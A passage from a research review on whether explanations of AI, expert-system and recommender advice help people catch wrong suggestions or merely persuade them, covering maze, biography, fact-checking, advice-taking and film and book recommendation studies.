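The second experiment tested explanations that were harder to use. Another 170 people read the AI's path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to follow through the maze. On both medium and hard mazes, their odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times those of people who had seen the highlighted path. They did not do detectably better or worse than people without explanations. This counts against the idea that simply having an explanation raises acceptance, at least in this task.

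In the third experiment, the researchers made the AI's mistakes on hard mazes easier to see. For 16 people the highlighted path stopped when it hit a wall, and for 15 it turned blue beyond the wall. The people who saw the blue path never accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group was very small and each person saw only three wrong suggestions. The design would also be of little use in practice, because software that can detect an illegal step could reject the answer automatically.

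In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned a bonus of one cent for each hard maze they solved correctly in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other half. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high with the smaller bonus. Highlighted paths again reduced overreliance.

These results support the rule, but money cannot be the only reward. Participants in the first three experiments earned nothing extra for a right answer, yet many evidently checked. A few said they enjoyed the mazes, and all needed a good approval rating to get work on the platform. If enjoyment and reputation also count as rewards, it is hard to predict how much someone will check.

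The last experiment measured how much 76 people valued an explanation. They chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with the suggestion and an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50 and moved up or down after each of five choices, towards the point where the person had no preference. Someone who reached that point at 70 credits valued the explanation at 30. On average, people valued a highlighted path 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones (95% interval 5 to 29). On medium mazes, they valued it 19 credits more than written directions (10 to 28). These averages fit the rule, but they do not show that the people who valued explanations most also caught the most errors.

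Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why earlier experiments found no benefit. People can easily judge a beer review without help, while following an argument about a law school question takes about as much effort as answering the question. Cognitive forcing also fits this reasoning, because it makes accepting advice without thinking take more effort. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos adds that developers have few methods whose explanations take much less work to check than the task itself. However, the effort of checking explains only why explanations fail to reduce overreliance. If explanations increase it, as they apparently did in two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, there must be another cause, such as a higher opinion of the AI or a persuasive argument.

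### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they help a person verify the AI's answer. An explanation must make verification easy enough to be worthwhile, even if it doesn't settle the matter completely.

They compare this with a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour every point in a network so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may require a very long search, but anyone can check a proposed one by looking at each connection once. Similarly, a highlighted path through a maze is easier to check than to find.

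If verification is cheap, even a poor AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labelling task with 1,000 possible labels, in which a person alone is right 80% of the time and the AI only 10%. If the explanations reveal exactly when the AI is right, the person can accept those answers and solve the rest alone. Provided that the person does equally well on the images the AI gets wrong, the team's accuracy is

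0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

The same type of explanation can let a reader verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. A reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose an AI labels a film review "positive" and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader has to go through the whole review to find the mistake.

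Some explanations can show that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. If a suggested path through a maze crosses a wall, that path fails, but a legal one might still exist. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, even a legal path to one of them is not enough, because the reader also needs to know how far away the others are. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each exit.

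Research on human groups supports the same conclusion. Laughlin and Ellis found that on problems with a demonstrable answer, such as mathematical puzzles, a group needed only one member with the right answer, as long as that member could show it was correct. The others must also know enough to recognise a correct solution. On matters of judgment, nobody can demonstrate that an answer is correct, so the group can only try to agree.

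Fok and Weld also classify 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judge that explanations allowed verification in five of them, including the mazes, and all five achieved complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people achieved it with only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. A stronger test would measure beforehand how long people take to check an answer and to solve the problem themselves.

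One objection is that an explanation can expose a mistake even if it can't verify the answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust it. Fok and Weld accept this but think such cases are rare, because an AI's wrong answers often come with plausible reasons. Even when the reason is clearly wrong, the diagnosis may be right, so the doctor still has to examine the scan from scratch.

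Others object that an explanation should above all be faithful to how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld reply that this matters less for a single decision, where a justification produced afterwards is good enough if a person can check it. A large model's thousands of weights may be a perfectly faithful explanation but useless to someone making a decision. They agree that faithful explanations can help people find faults in a model or learn over time what it does well. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* similarly argues that researchers should design and evaluate explanations for a specific use.

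### Hard to solve or hard to decide

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which difficulty had a different effect. In it, 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon, physician and professor. An AI suggested an answer, and 97 participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it.

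The researchers studied 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, and measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) ÷ 0.8.

The score is 0 if everyone chooses the same profession and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all five. It is 0.5 if 60% choose the same one. Scores for the 14 biographies ranged from 0.10 to 0.66.

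On easy biographies, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with highlights than without them. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people accepted slightly more wrong suggestions with highlights. The change with difficulty was statistically significant (p = 0.039). But when the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared people's choices in each condition with their choices without AI, the results with and without highlights did not differ significantly in any group. The effect of highlights on accuracy also did not change significantly with difficulty (p = 0.118), so the result is tentative.

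The maze and biography results can both be right because they involve different kinds of difficulty. A larger maze takes longer to solve, but it still has one clear answer, and a highlighted path keeps the check short. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but several professions seem plausible even after careful reading, so checking the AI's advice improves accuracy less. If careful checking gets someone to only 80% accuracy and the AI is right 80% of the time, checking makes them no more accurate than accepting its advice every time.

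The benefit on easy biographies is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues predicted no effect there, and the cost-benefit account also implies none, since people could easily choose the profession themselves. They now suggest that people who already know the answer can use it to judge the AI's reasons. If so, this kind of explanation helps mainly where people least need advice, though it could still be useful to someone supervising many simple automated decisions.

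### Reading the evidence itself

A system can show the evidence behind its answer instead of an explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, such as "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics". An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty. It was right on half of them. Participants could click to open, on the same screen, the two passages the AI had used. They then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

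Some participants saw reasons for the verdict, others saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third group saw no reasons.

| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every passage | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Right verdicts used | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39% | 32% | 36% |

People who saw reasons were much less likely to open all the evidence, which suggests they treated the explanation as a substitute for checking. Yet overreliance did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.31). The explanations quoted or summarised the passages, so people may have learned enough from them to notice some mistakes.

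Easy access probably encouraged people to look. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one passage, while most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked a link to an outside page. The tasks also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of convenience.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes the same experiment, reports that people used the AI's verdict in 50% of decisions where they said they had used the evidence and 64% of decisions where they did not. People may look at the evidence because they already have doubts, so this difference doesn't prove that evidence makes them more careful. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The comparison also combines right and wrong verdicts, so lower acceptance may not mean that people were better at telling them apart.

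People who used the explanations more often scored higher on a questionnaire about relying on the AI (r = 0.26), and those who used the evidence more often scored lower (r = −0.29). The questionnaire measured attitudes rather than decisions, and the analysis may contain an error. The reported correlation between these scores and use of the AI's verdicts is positive across all participants but negative within each of the three groups. The groups had similar average scores and used the verdicts about equally often, so these results are very unlikely to both be correct.

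### Which answers are cheap to check

Whether an explanation can make checking cheap depends on what would settle the question.

| Task | What would settle it | Can an explanation provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the exit of a maze | An unbroken path | Yes |
| Answering a factual question | A passage from a trusted source | Yes, if such a source exists |
| Judging whether a review is positive | The whole review | Only in part |
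| Detecting a fake hotel review | Knowing whether the writer stayed there | No |
| Predicting reoffending or loan repayment | What the person later does | No |
| Diagnosing a disease | Often another test or the course of the illness | Sometimes |

Forecasts are the clearest example of advice that people cannot check when they make the decision. Two loan applicants may look identical on paper, yet one may repay and the other default. An explanation can show that the AI used the wrong income figure, but even a flawless explanation cannot confirm the prediction.

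Diagnoses vary in how easily a doctor can check them. A doctor may be able to confirm a visible abnormality once an AI points to it, but highlighting an ambiguous shadow does not show what caused it. Zhang and colleagues suggest supporting such recommendations with medical literature, which doctors already use to assess suggestions from colleagues, but reading it also takes time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Such evidence can justify using the tool in general, but a doctor cannot use it to identify which diagnoses are wrong.

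## Reasons given with advice from people and from expert systems

Psychologists have for decades studied the advice people give each other with reasons. Since the 1970s, engineers have also built expert systems that give reasons for their advice. These programs apply rules obtained from human specialists. Both groups have tested whether reasons make people use advice more, but few of their experiments show whether people use the right advice.

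### How far people follow a stranger's estimate

The standard experiment is the judge-advisor procedure, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. One person, the judge, makes a first estimate, receives an advisor's estimate and makes the final decision alone. Many AI experiments use the same sequence. Treffenstädt (2017) points out in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* that the advisor often takes no active part, because judges only see numbers from a computer or an earlier experiment.

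In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to date 15 historical events. For each event, they then saw another student's estimate and could revise their own. Accurate final answers earned a bonus. The advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised, with an average error of 50 years compared with the students' 56, yet the average weight of advice was only 0.27. Researchers call this tendency to underweight advice "advice discounting".

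For example, suppose a student dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and an adviser says 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the average of the two dates would be less than two years out. A student who gave the advice a weight of 0.27 would answer 1885 and be 16 years out.

Even so, the advice reduced the students' average error by 20%, to 45 years. A simple model shows why a small shift helps so much. Suppose the judge and the adviser make independent errors of the same typical size, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, then

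remaining error = √((1 − w)² + w²) × original error.

Giving an equally good adviser's estimate a weight of 0.27 reduces the typical error by 22%, and the ideal weight of 0.5 reduces it by 29%, so discounting the advice loses little accuracy. When Yaniv recalculated the students' answers with an extra 0.17 of weight on the advice, their errors fell by only another 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

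### Reasons that only the judge knows

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) argues that people discount advice because they know why they hold their own opinion but not why the adviser disagrees, so their own opinion seems better supported. This implies that people would give advice more weight if the adviser also gave reasons.

Yaniv's results fit this account. The half of the students who knew more history weighted advice at 0.20, and the other half weighted it at 0.33. People who know more can presumably think of more reasons for their own answer, but they may also just be more confident. All the advice consisted only of numbers, so the experiment could not show what effect adding reasons would have.

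In another of Yaniv's experiments, half of the advice pointed towards the true date and half pointed away from it. The 76 participants gave the helpful advice an average weight of about 0.34 and the unhelpful advice about 0.28. They saw no reasons for the advice but could still tell helpful from unhelpful to a small extent, probably because the helpful advice agreed better with other things they knew.

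### Discounting one's own estimate

Other researchers doubt that people discount advice mainly because they lack the adviser's reasons. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged two estimates when both came from others. They conclude that neither access to reasons nor an inflated view of one's own ability adequately explains this difference.

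To test the account, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, asked online participants to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them each of their answers beside another person's. On one or two questions, they secretly presented the participant's own estimate as the other person's advice and a different number as the participant's own. If people relied on the reasons behind their original estimate, they should have preferred the "advice" and given it a weight above 0.5.

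| Experiment | Weight of ordinary advice | Weight of own estimate labelled as advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4, with instructions to answer quickly | 0.16 | 0.22 |

These averages exclude the 16% to 32% of participants who said they had noticed the trick. The rest preferred whichever number they believed was theirs, so the original reasons cannot be the whole explanation. People may instead have invented reasons for the number attributed to them. Trouche and colleagues consider this unlikely because people discounted the advice just as much when asked to hurry. But the hurried participants took 5.4 seconds per answer instead of 6.3, so they may still have had time to think of a reason.

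*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018) emphasises confidence and trust. Participants estimating the number of coins in a glass gave a weight of 0.51 to advice from an adviser described as trained, compared with 0.20 for advice from a novice. The "trained" adviser's estimates were also more accurate, so the description may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the result shows that people do not always discount advice heavily.

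Despite these objections, reasons could increase the use of advice, even if a lack of reasons is not why people discount it. Trouche and colleagues suggest that people are wary of what others tell them because others may have different interests, and that either trust or a strong argument can overcome this wariness.

### Market research and gut feelings

Tzioti, Wierenga and van Osselaer (2014), in *The Effect of Intuitive Advice Justification on Advice Taking*, varied the reason while keeping the advice the same. Tzioti's dissertation (2010), *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice*, contains an earlier version of the work. In the dissertation's first experiment, 76 business students played a junior manager deciding whether to launch an American brand of potato chips in Italy. A colleague of the same rank gave three points in favour, including that Italians are keen on American products. Some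 students read only the points. For others, each point began with a phrase such as "My gut tells me" or "The market research data tell me".

The average weight of advice was 0.16 without a reason, 0.31 with an appeal to data and 0.03 with an appeal to intuition. The difference between data and intuition is clear. The differences between each appeal and no reason are less certain, because the published p-values of 0.04 appear to come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give about 0.07.

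Two further experiments varied the adviser's rank, and one of them also changed the task to choosing which of two films to distribute.

| Task | Adviser | Appeal to intuition | Appeal to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching potato chips | Junior | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Launching potato chips | Senior | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Choosing a film | Junior | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Choosing a film | Senior | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The adviser's rank strongly affected how people responded to advice justified by intuition, but hardly affected how they responded to advice justified by data. Tzioti suggests that people use seniority to judge whose intuition they can trust, but see analysis as accurate whoever does it. A follow-up with online workers and Brazilian professionals, *Advisor gender and advice justification in advice taking*, also found that people generally valued analytic reasons more than intuitive ones.

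The colleague justified the advice with "The market research data tell me" but never showed the students any data. This reason resembles the empty explanations in AI experiments and probably works by making the adviser seem competent. The appeal to intuition shows that a reason can also lower acceptance if it makes the adviser seem careless. Neither decision had a right answer, so the experiments cannot show whether either kind of reason helped people tell good advice from bad.

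### Arguments that people could check

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, distinguished right advice from wrong. They gave 42 students in Paris three short mathematical problems that tempt people into a wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents. After answering, each student saw another person's answer and argument.

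Students who had been wrong changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases after seeing an argument for the right answer. Students who had been right changed their minds in none of 35 cases after seeing an argument for the wrong answer. An online experiment used a logic puzzle in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is single. Nobody knows whether Linda is married. Participants had to decide whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person.

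In one puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married, Patrick is not, and the question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she is not, married Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly answer that nobody can tell. After being given the argument for yes, 65 of the 166 people who had given that wrong answer changed their minds, and 62 of them could then justify the right one. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle was persuaded by an argument for the wrong answer.

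The contrast exaggerates how well people resist bad arguments. People who had solved the puzzle had probably already considered and rejected the tempting answer, so they learned nothing new from the argument for it. A small control experiment gives better evidence. The researchers asked instead whether a married person is looking at another married person, which nobody can tell from the facts given. They showed people the old argument for "yes" alongside one for the correct answer. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed their mind, so most noticed that the old argument no longer worked.

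Reasons helped people tell right answers from wrong ones because they could check each step. A sound argument, like the highlighted paths in the maze experiments, makes an answer easier to verify than to find. The experiments with arguments had no group that saw only the other person's answer, so they cannot show how many people would have reconsidered without an argument. More than half of the people who had been wrong kept their answer even after seeing a sound argument.

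### Why expert systems gave explanations

MYCIN was an expert system from the 1970s that advised doctors on infections. Its builders describe the origin of its explanations in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. They started with a command that displayed the rule the system was applying, in programming code, so that a programmer could find mistakes. The team then realised that doctors could use it too if the rule appeared in English. Later versions let a doctor type WHY repeatedly to follow the reasoning up to the system's overall goal, or HOW to see the steps that led to a conclusion.

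The builders list five purposes for explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They argue that doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do with the advice, so they must understand its basis and sometimes need persuading that it is appropriate. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable advice system. The survey does not show whether explanations helped doctors notice bad advice.

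Some of these purposes can conflict. A doctor who reads a rule may notice that it does not suit the patient and reject the advice, which helps with debugging but reduces acceptance. MYCIN's explanations made this possible because they showed the rules the system had used. A language model asked to defend an answer may instead give reasons that played no part in reaching it.

### Acceptance as the measure of success

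In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested three kinds of explanation with 20 practising auditors, who evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system. A trace shows the rules and steps that led to a conclusion, a justification gives the underlying theory or causes, and a strategy explanation describes the system's overall plan for solving the problem. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their beliefs most.

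Ye and Johnson counted greater acceptance as success. They expect their findings to apply to other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. But in such fields, greater acceptance is poor evidence that explanations help. If auditors cannot readily tell whether a conclusion is correct, a persuasive justification may lead them to accept a wrong conclusion as easily as a right one. The advantage of justifications over traces was also found in a very small sample.

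A larger experiment tested a working system with 146 insolvency professionals (64 partners or managers and 82 less senior staff). They followed its recommendation more often when it offered explanations. The less experienced staff made more use of general explanations available while they were entering information. The experts made more use of explanations shown after the recommendation, and those who used them more also followed the recommendation more closely. The explanations may therefore have persuaded experts too, but the professionals chose which explanations to read, so experts who already agreed with the system may have read more of them. As in the auditing study, following the advice more often does not show that people made better decisions.

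Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, studied explanations from a decision support system, a program that uses a model to give advice. In their study, 116 business students in Turkey saw 30 graphs of share prices, each with a forecast for the next week and a range likely to contain the price. The explanations were either short or long, and worded either confidently ("certainly responsible") or hesitantly ("may have led to").

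The researchers predicted that long explanations and confident ones would be more persuasive, but their results supported neither prediction. In every group, students changed 41% to 45% of the single-number forecasts. When the forecasts were ranges, students made the smallest changes on average after long, confident explanations, but left the most ranges unchanged after short, hesitant ones. The significance tests treated 3,480 forecasts as independent although they came from 116 people, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

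The perceived helpfulness of an explanation was a much better predictor of whether people changed the forecast. A subgroup of 47 students changed 27% of the single-number forecasts when they rated the explanation as helpful and 55% when they rated it as misleading. This difference may partly reflect the forecasts themselves, since someone who finds a forecast plausible has reason to approve of its explanation.

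Every student saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether having an explanation raised acceptance. Gönül and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting study by Lawrence and colleagues in which both technical explanations and explanations written for managers raised acceptance. The explanations Gönül and colleagues used were partly fictional. One attributed a rise in the share price to a new government subsidy, although the researchers had generated the prices artificially and a standard formula had produced the forecast.

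### From human advisers to AI

People also discount numerical advice from machines. Yaniv cites an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people gave their own forecasts about twice as much weight as a statistical model's. Making people rely more on advice can therefore help, but how much depends on the adviser's accuracy. In the simple model of independent errors, the ideal weight is

own error² ÷ (own error² + adviser's error²).

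If an AI's typical error is half the user's, the ideal weight for the user to give its advice is 0.8. Raising the weight from 0.27 to 0.8 would then cut the user's error by 55% instead of 26%. But if the AI is only as accurate as the user, the same increase would cut the error by 18% instead of 22%. Reasons that raise the weight of all advice therefore help most when the adviser is much more accurate than the person advised. Similarly, in AI experiments, explanations raised accuracy mainly when the model was more accurate.

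People may also discount advice less when they see it before forming an opinion. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which people without a prior opinion used others' estimates in a largely unbiased way. Many AI systems show their recommendation immediately, so their users may discount it less. If so, persuasive reasons are more likely to make them rely on it too much.

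People can question a human adviser's reasons. In another experiment by Trouche, Sander and Mercier, students tried the puzzle about Paul and Linda alone and then in small groups, and the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. The analysis included 11 groups in which someone had already solved the puzzle alone. All 11 adopted the right answer, although in four of them that person was not the most confident member. A single printed argument had persuaded fewer than half of the people who were wrong, perhaps because they had no way to get their objections answered. A fixed display of highlights or feature weights has the same limitation. A chatbot can answer questions, but it may defend a wrong answer. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people also asked fewer follow-up questions when the answer came with an explanation.

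Giving bad advice can also damage a human adviser's reputation. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people quickly form opinions of advisers and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. A colleague who expects to be asked for advice again therefore has a reason not to defend a weak conclusion too strongly. An AI system can lose its users' trust too, but its developer bears the consequences, and the system's explanations will be more restrained as a result only if the developer designs or trains it that way. Reputation is an imperfect safeguard even among people. *Trust is a two way street* reports that people expect confident advisers to be more accurate, although confidence and accuracy are at most weakly related, and that some advisers exaggerate their confidence to gain influence.

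Social obligations may also make people accept human advice. Treffenstädt cites Harvey and Fischer's suggestion that people are reluctant to ignore advice completely because the adviser might take offence and stop helping. People have less reason to be polite to a program, so part of the effect of human advice may not carry over to AI.

Gönül and colleagues describe research by Wærn and Ramberg in which participants trusted human advisers more on easy tasks but seemed to trust computers more on hard ones, where the participants' own answers were rarely right. If the same is true of current AI systems, people will trust an AI's explanation most when they are least able to check it.

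## Persuasion and good choices as separate goals in recommender systems

Recommender systems suggest films, books and other items that a person may like. Early on, researchers in this field separated two goals, persuasion and effectiveness, that studies of expert systems had treated as one by counting greater acceptance as success. A persuasive explanation gets people to choose the item, while an effective one helps them predict whether they will like it. If a film is dull, an effective explanation discourages most people from watching it.

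### Willingness to see a film

*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000) tested 21 displays on 78 users of the film website MovieLens. The site used the ratings of people with similar tastes, known as neighbours, to predict how much someone would like a film. Users saw a recommendation with each display and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to see the film.

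| Display | Average willingness |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of neighbours' ratings, grouped into good, neutral and bad | 5.25 |
| How often MovieLens had been right in the past | 5.19 |
| The film's similarity to others the user had rated | 4.97 |
| The user's favourite actor or actress is in it | 4.92 |
| No explanation | about 4.5 |
| Average rating from all users | 3.94 |

The second most persuasive display gave no reason to like the film itself. It resembled the accuracy statement that raised acceptance in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment. Some displays made people less willing to see the film than they were with no explanation.

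Nobody in this experiment watched a film afterwards, so a display could score well by making every film sound good, including those the user would have disliked.

### Measuring how far an explanation oversells

Bilgic and Mooney (2005) proposed a way to detect this in *Explaining Recommendations*. A person rates an item after seeing only the explanation, tries the item and rates it again. The measure is

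overselling = rating from the explanation − rating after trying the item.

If someone rates a book 5 out of 5 based on an explanation and 3 after reading the book, the difference shows that the explanation oversold it by two points. A negative difference means the explanation undersold the book.

In the study, 34 people used a book recommender called LIBRA. Each person rated a recommended book from each of three explanations, without seeing its title or author. The neighbour explanation was a bar chart of similar users' ratings, like the most persuasive display on MovieLens. The keyword explanation listed words in the book's description that matched the person's tastes, and the influence explanation listed the books the person had already rated that most affected the recommendation. Participants then read about the book online, as a substitute for reading it, and rated it again.

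| Explanation | First rating | Final rating | Average overselling | Standard deviation of overselling | Correlation between ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 4.49 | 3.75 | 0.74 | 1.21 | −0.02 |
| Keyword | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.00 | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| Influence | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 0.23 |

The neighbour chart led people to overestimate how much they would like books by about three quarters of a point (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.16). It also did not help them predict which books they would like. A likely reason is that the system recommends books that similar users rated highly, so the chart looks favourable for almost every recommended book.

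The other two explanations did not oversell on average, but this does not make them accurate. Suppose someone eventually rates four books 2, 4, 1 and 5, and two explanations lead to these first ratings:

| | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Average overselling | Average error, ignoring direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final rating | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | | | |
| First rating, explanation A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −0.8 |
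| First rating, explanation B | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Explanation A is badly wrong about every book, but its overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average. The correlation reveals the problem because it shows whether people gave higher first ratings to the books they ended up liking more. The average is still needed because an explanation that made every first rating exactly one point too high would have a perfect correlation and still oversell every book.

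By this standard, even the better explanations in the experiment were weak. The correlation for keywords was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the one for influence could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The final ratings had a standard deviation of 1.02, so someone who guessed the average rating of 3.75 for every book would have made smaller errors than participants did with either explanation. Participants could not have known that average, but the comparison shows how little the explanations helped them judge a particular book.

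### Seven goals and four experiments

Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven goals an explanation can have:

| Goal | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Reveal how the system works |
| Scrutability | Let people correct the system's mistakes |
| Trust | Make people more confident in the system |
| Effectiveness | Lead people to choices that suit them |
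| Persuasiveness | Get people to take the item |
| Efficiency | Save people time in deciding |
| Satisfaction | Make the system more pleasant or simpler to use |

Some of these goals can conflict. Persuasiveness may reduce effectiveness, and transparency may lower trust if users see that the system works badly. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore argue that researchers should state which goal they are testing and choose a measure that fits it. For example, counting how many recommendations people accept usually measures persuasiveness.

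The researchers expected personalised explanations to improve both effectiveness and satisfaction. In four experiments with 33 to 48 people each, participants described their tastes, then rated randomly chosen items. One group saw a simple statement about popularity or other people's ratings, such as whether a film was in IMDb's top 100. A second group saw features of the item, such as a film's genre and director. The third saw features chosen to match their interests, such as a favourite actor.

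In the first three experiments, participants read Amazon reviews before rating the item again. In the fourth, they watched short films. The table shows how much their ratings changed, ignoring direction, and how good they thought the explanation was at first. Both measures use seven-point scales. A smaller change in rating means a more effective explanation.

| Experiment | Change in rating: simple / features / personalised | Opinion of explanation: simple / features / personalised |
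|---|---|---|
| Films, first test | 1.38 / 1.14 / 1.40 | 2.38 / 2.50 / 3.09 |
| Films, second test | – / 0.96 / 1.33 | – / 2.72 / 3.31 |
| Cameras | 1.77 / 1.14 / 1.88 | 2.83 / 2.38 / 3.27 |
| Short films, watched | 1.09 / 1.78 / 1.69 | 2.55 / 3.51 / 3.21 |

The conflict between the goals is clearest for cameras. People liked personalised explanations significantly more than standard features, but their first ratings were significantly less accurate when they saw personalised explanations. They declined to rate only 1.6% of the cameras, compared with 16.7% with standard features. Personalised explanations thus helped people form an opinion, though often an inaccurate one. But the accuracy measure leaves out the cameras people declined to rate, which may have made standard features look more effective than they were.

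The camera result also depends on the reviews, which were mostly positive. People in every group rated the cameras higher after reading the reviews. An explanation could therefore seem accurate because it matched the reviewers' enthusiasm, even if the buyer would later have been disappointed.

Watching the films removed this problem and changed the results. Ratings now changed least for people who saw the simple statement, but they had declined to rate 28.9% of the films beforehand. Many others gave the middle rating of 4, which can be wrong by at most three points on a seven-point scale. An uninformative explanation can therefore look effective because it leaves people undecided. Personalised explanations were no more effective than standard features, and people no longer liked them more. Many of the personalised explanations named actors whom participants had never heard of.

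This experiment also gives a real example of errors cancelling out. With standard features, people's first ratings were on average only 0.08 points too low, but the average size of the error, ignoring direction, was 1.78 points.

Personalisation never detectably improved people's predictions in these experiments, although people often liked it. Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that it reduced effectiveness in most cases, but their evidence for harm is weaker than that, since only the camera experiment found a significant disadvantage compared with standard features.

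### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a different explanation for every user and item, but most recent studies only ask people what they think of the explanations. The survey *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025) reports that most researchers evaluate recommendation explanations this way. A typical questionnaire asks people who have not yet seen a film whether an explanation helps them judge how much they will like it.

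Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, asked 326 people to rate explanations of film recommendations for effectiveness, persuasion and three other qualities. Participants generally liked every version. The researchers had prompted the language model to write explanations that "spark curiosity and interest", which is a persuasive goal. The study has no ratings from after people watched the films, so a high score for effectiveness may only mean that the text was appealing. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) found that explanations tied to a person's viewing history increased their intention to watch a film, which is also a measure of persuasiveness.

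People may even prefer invented reasons. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain film recommendations in five versions, with different amounts of information. Each of the 216 participants saw only one version. In one, the model knew neither the user's tastes nor how the system had chosen the film, so it made up preferences. Participants who saw that version gave it an average of 3.63 out of 5 across six questions, compared with 3.12 for a version based on the system's actual reasoning.

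The invented explanations may have been rated higher for other reasons. The factual ones were usually a single sentence, and participants tended to give longer explanations higher ratings. Participants also judged recommendations made for other people. Someone reading a false claim about their own love of westerns would be more likely to notice the error.

In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) offered 529 people four instant coffees or four hotels that matched their stated preferences. Two of the four had a sustainability feature, such as recyclable packaging. Mentioning the feature plainly left choices almost unchanged, even with a badge beside the item. The share of people who chose a sustainable option was 69% when the explanation framed the same feature more persuasively and 67% when it appealed to what most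 other people do.

The wording therefore had a larger effect than the information. People were no less satisfied with their choice, but they answered right after choosing, before drinking the coffee or staying at the hotel, so their answers could not show whether the explanation had led them to something they would enjoy less. A sustainable choice may still be worthwhile for its effect on the environment, but that is a different goal from predicting what the buyer will enjoy.

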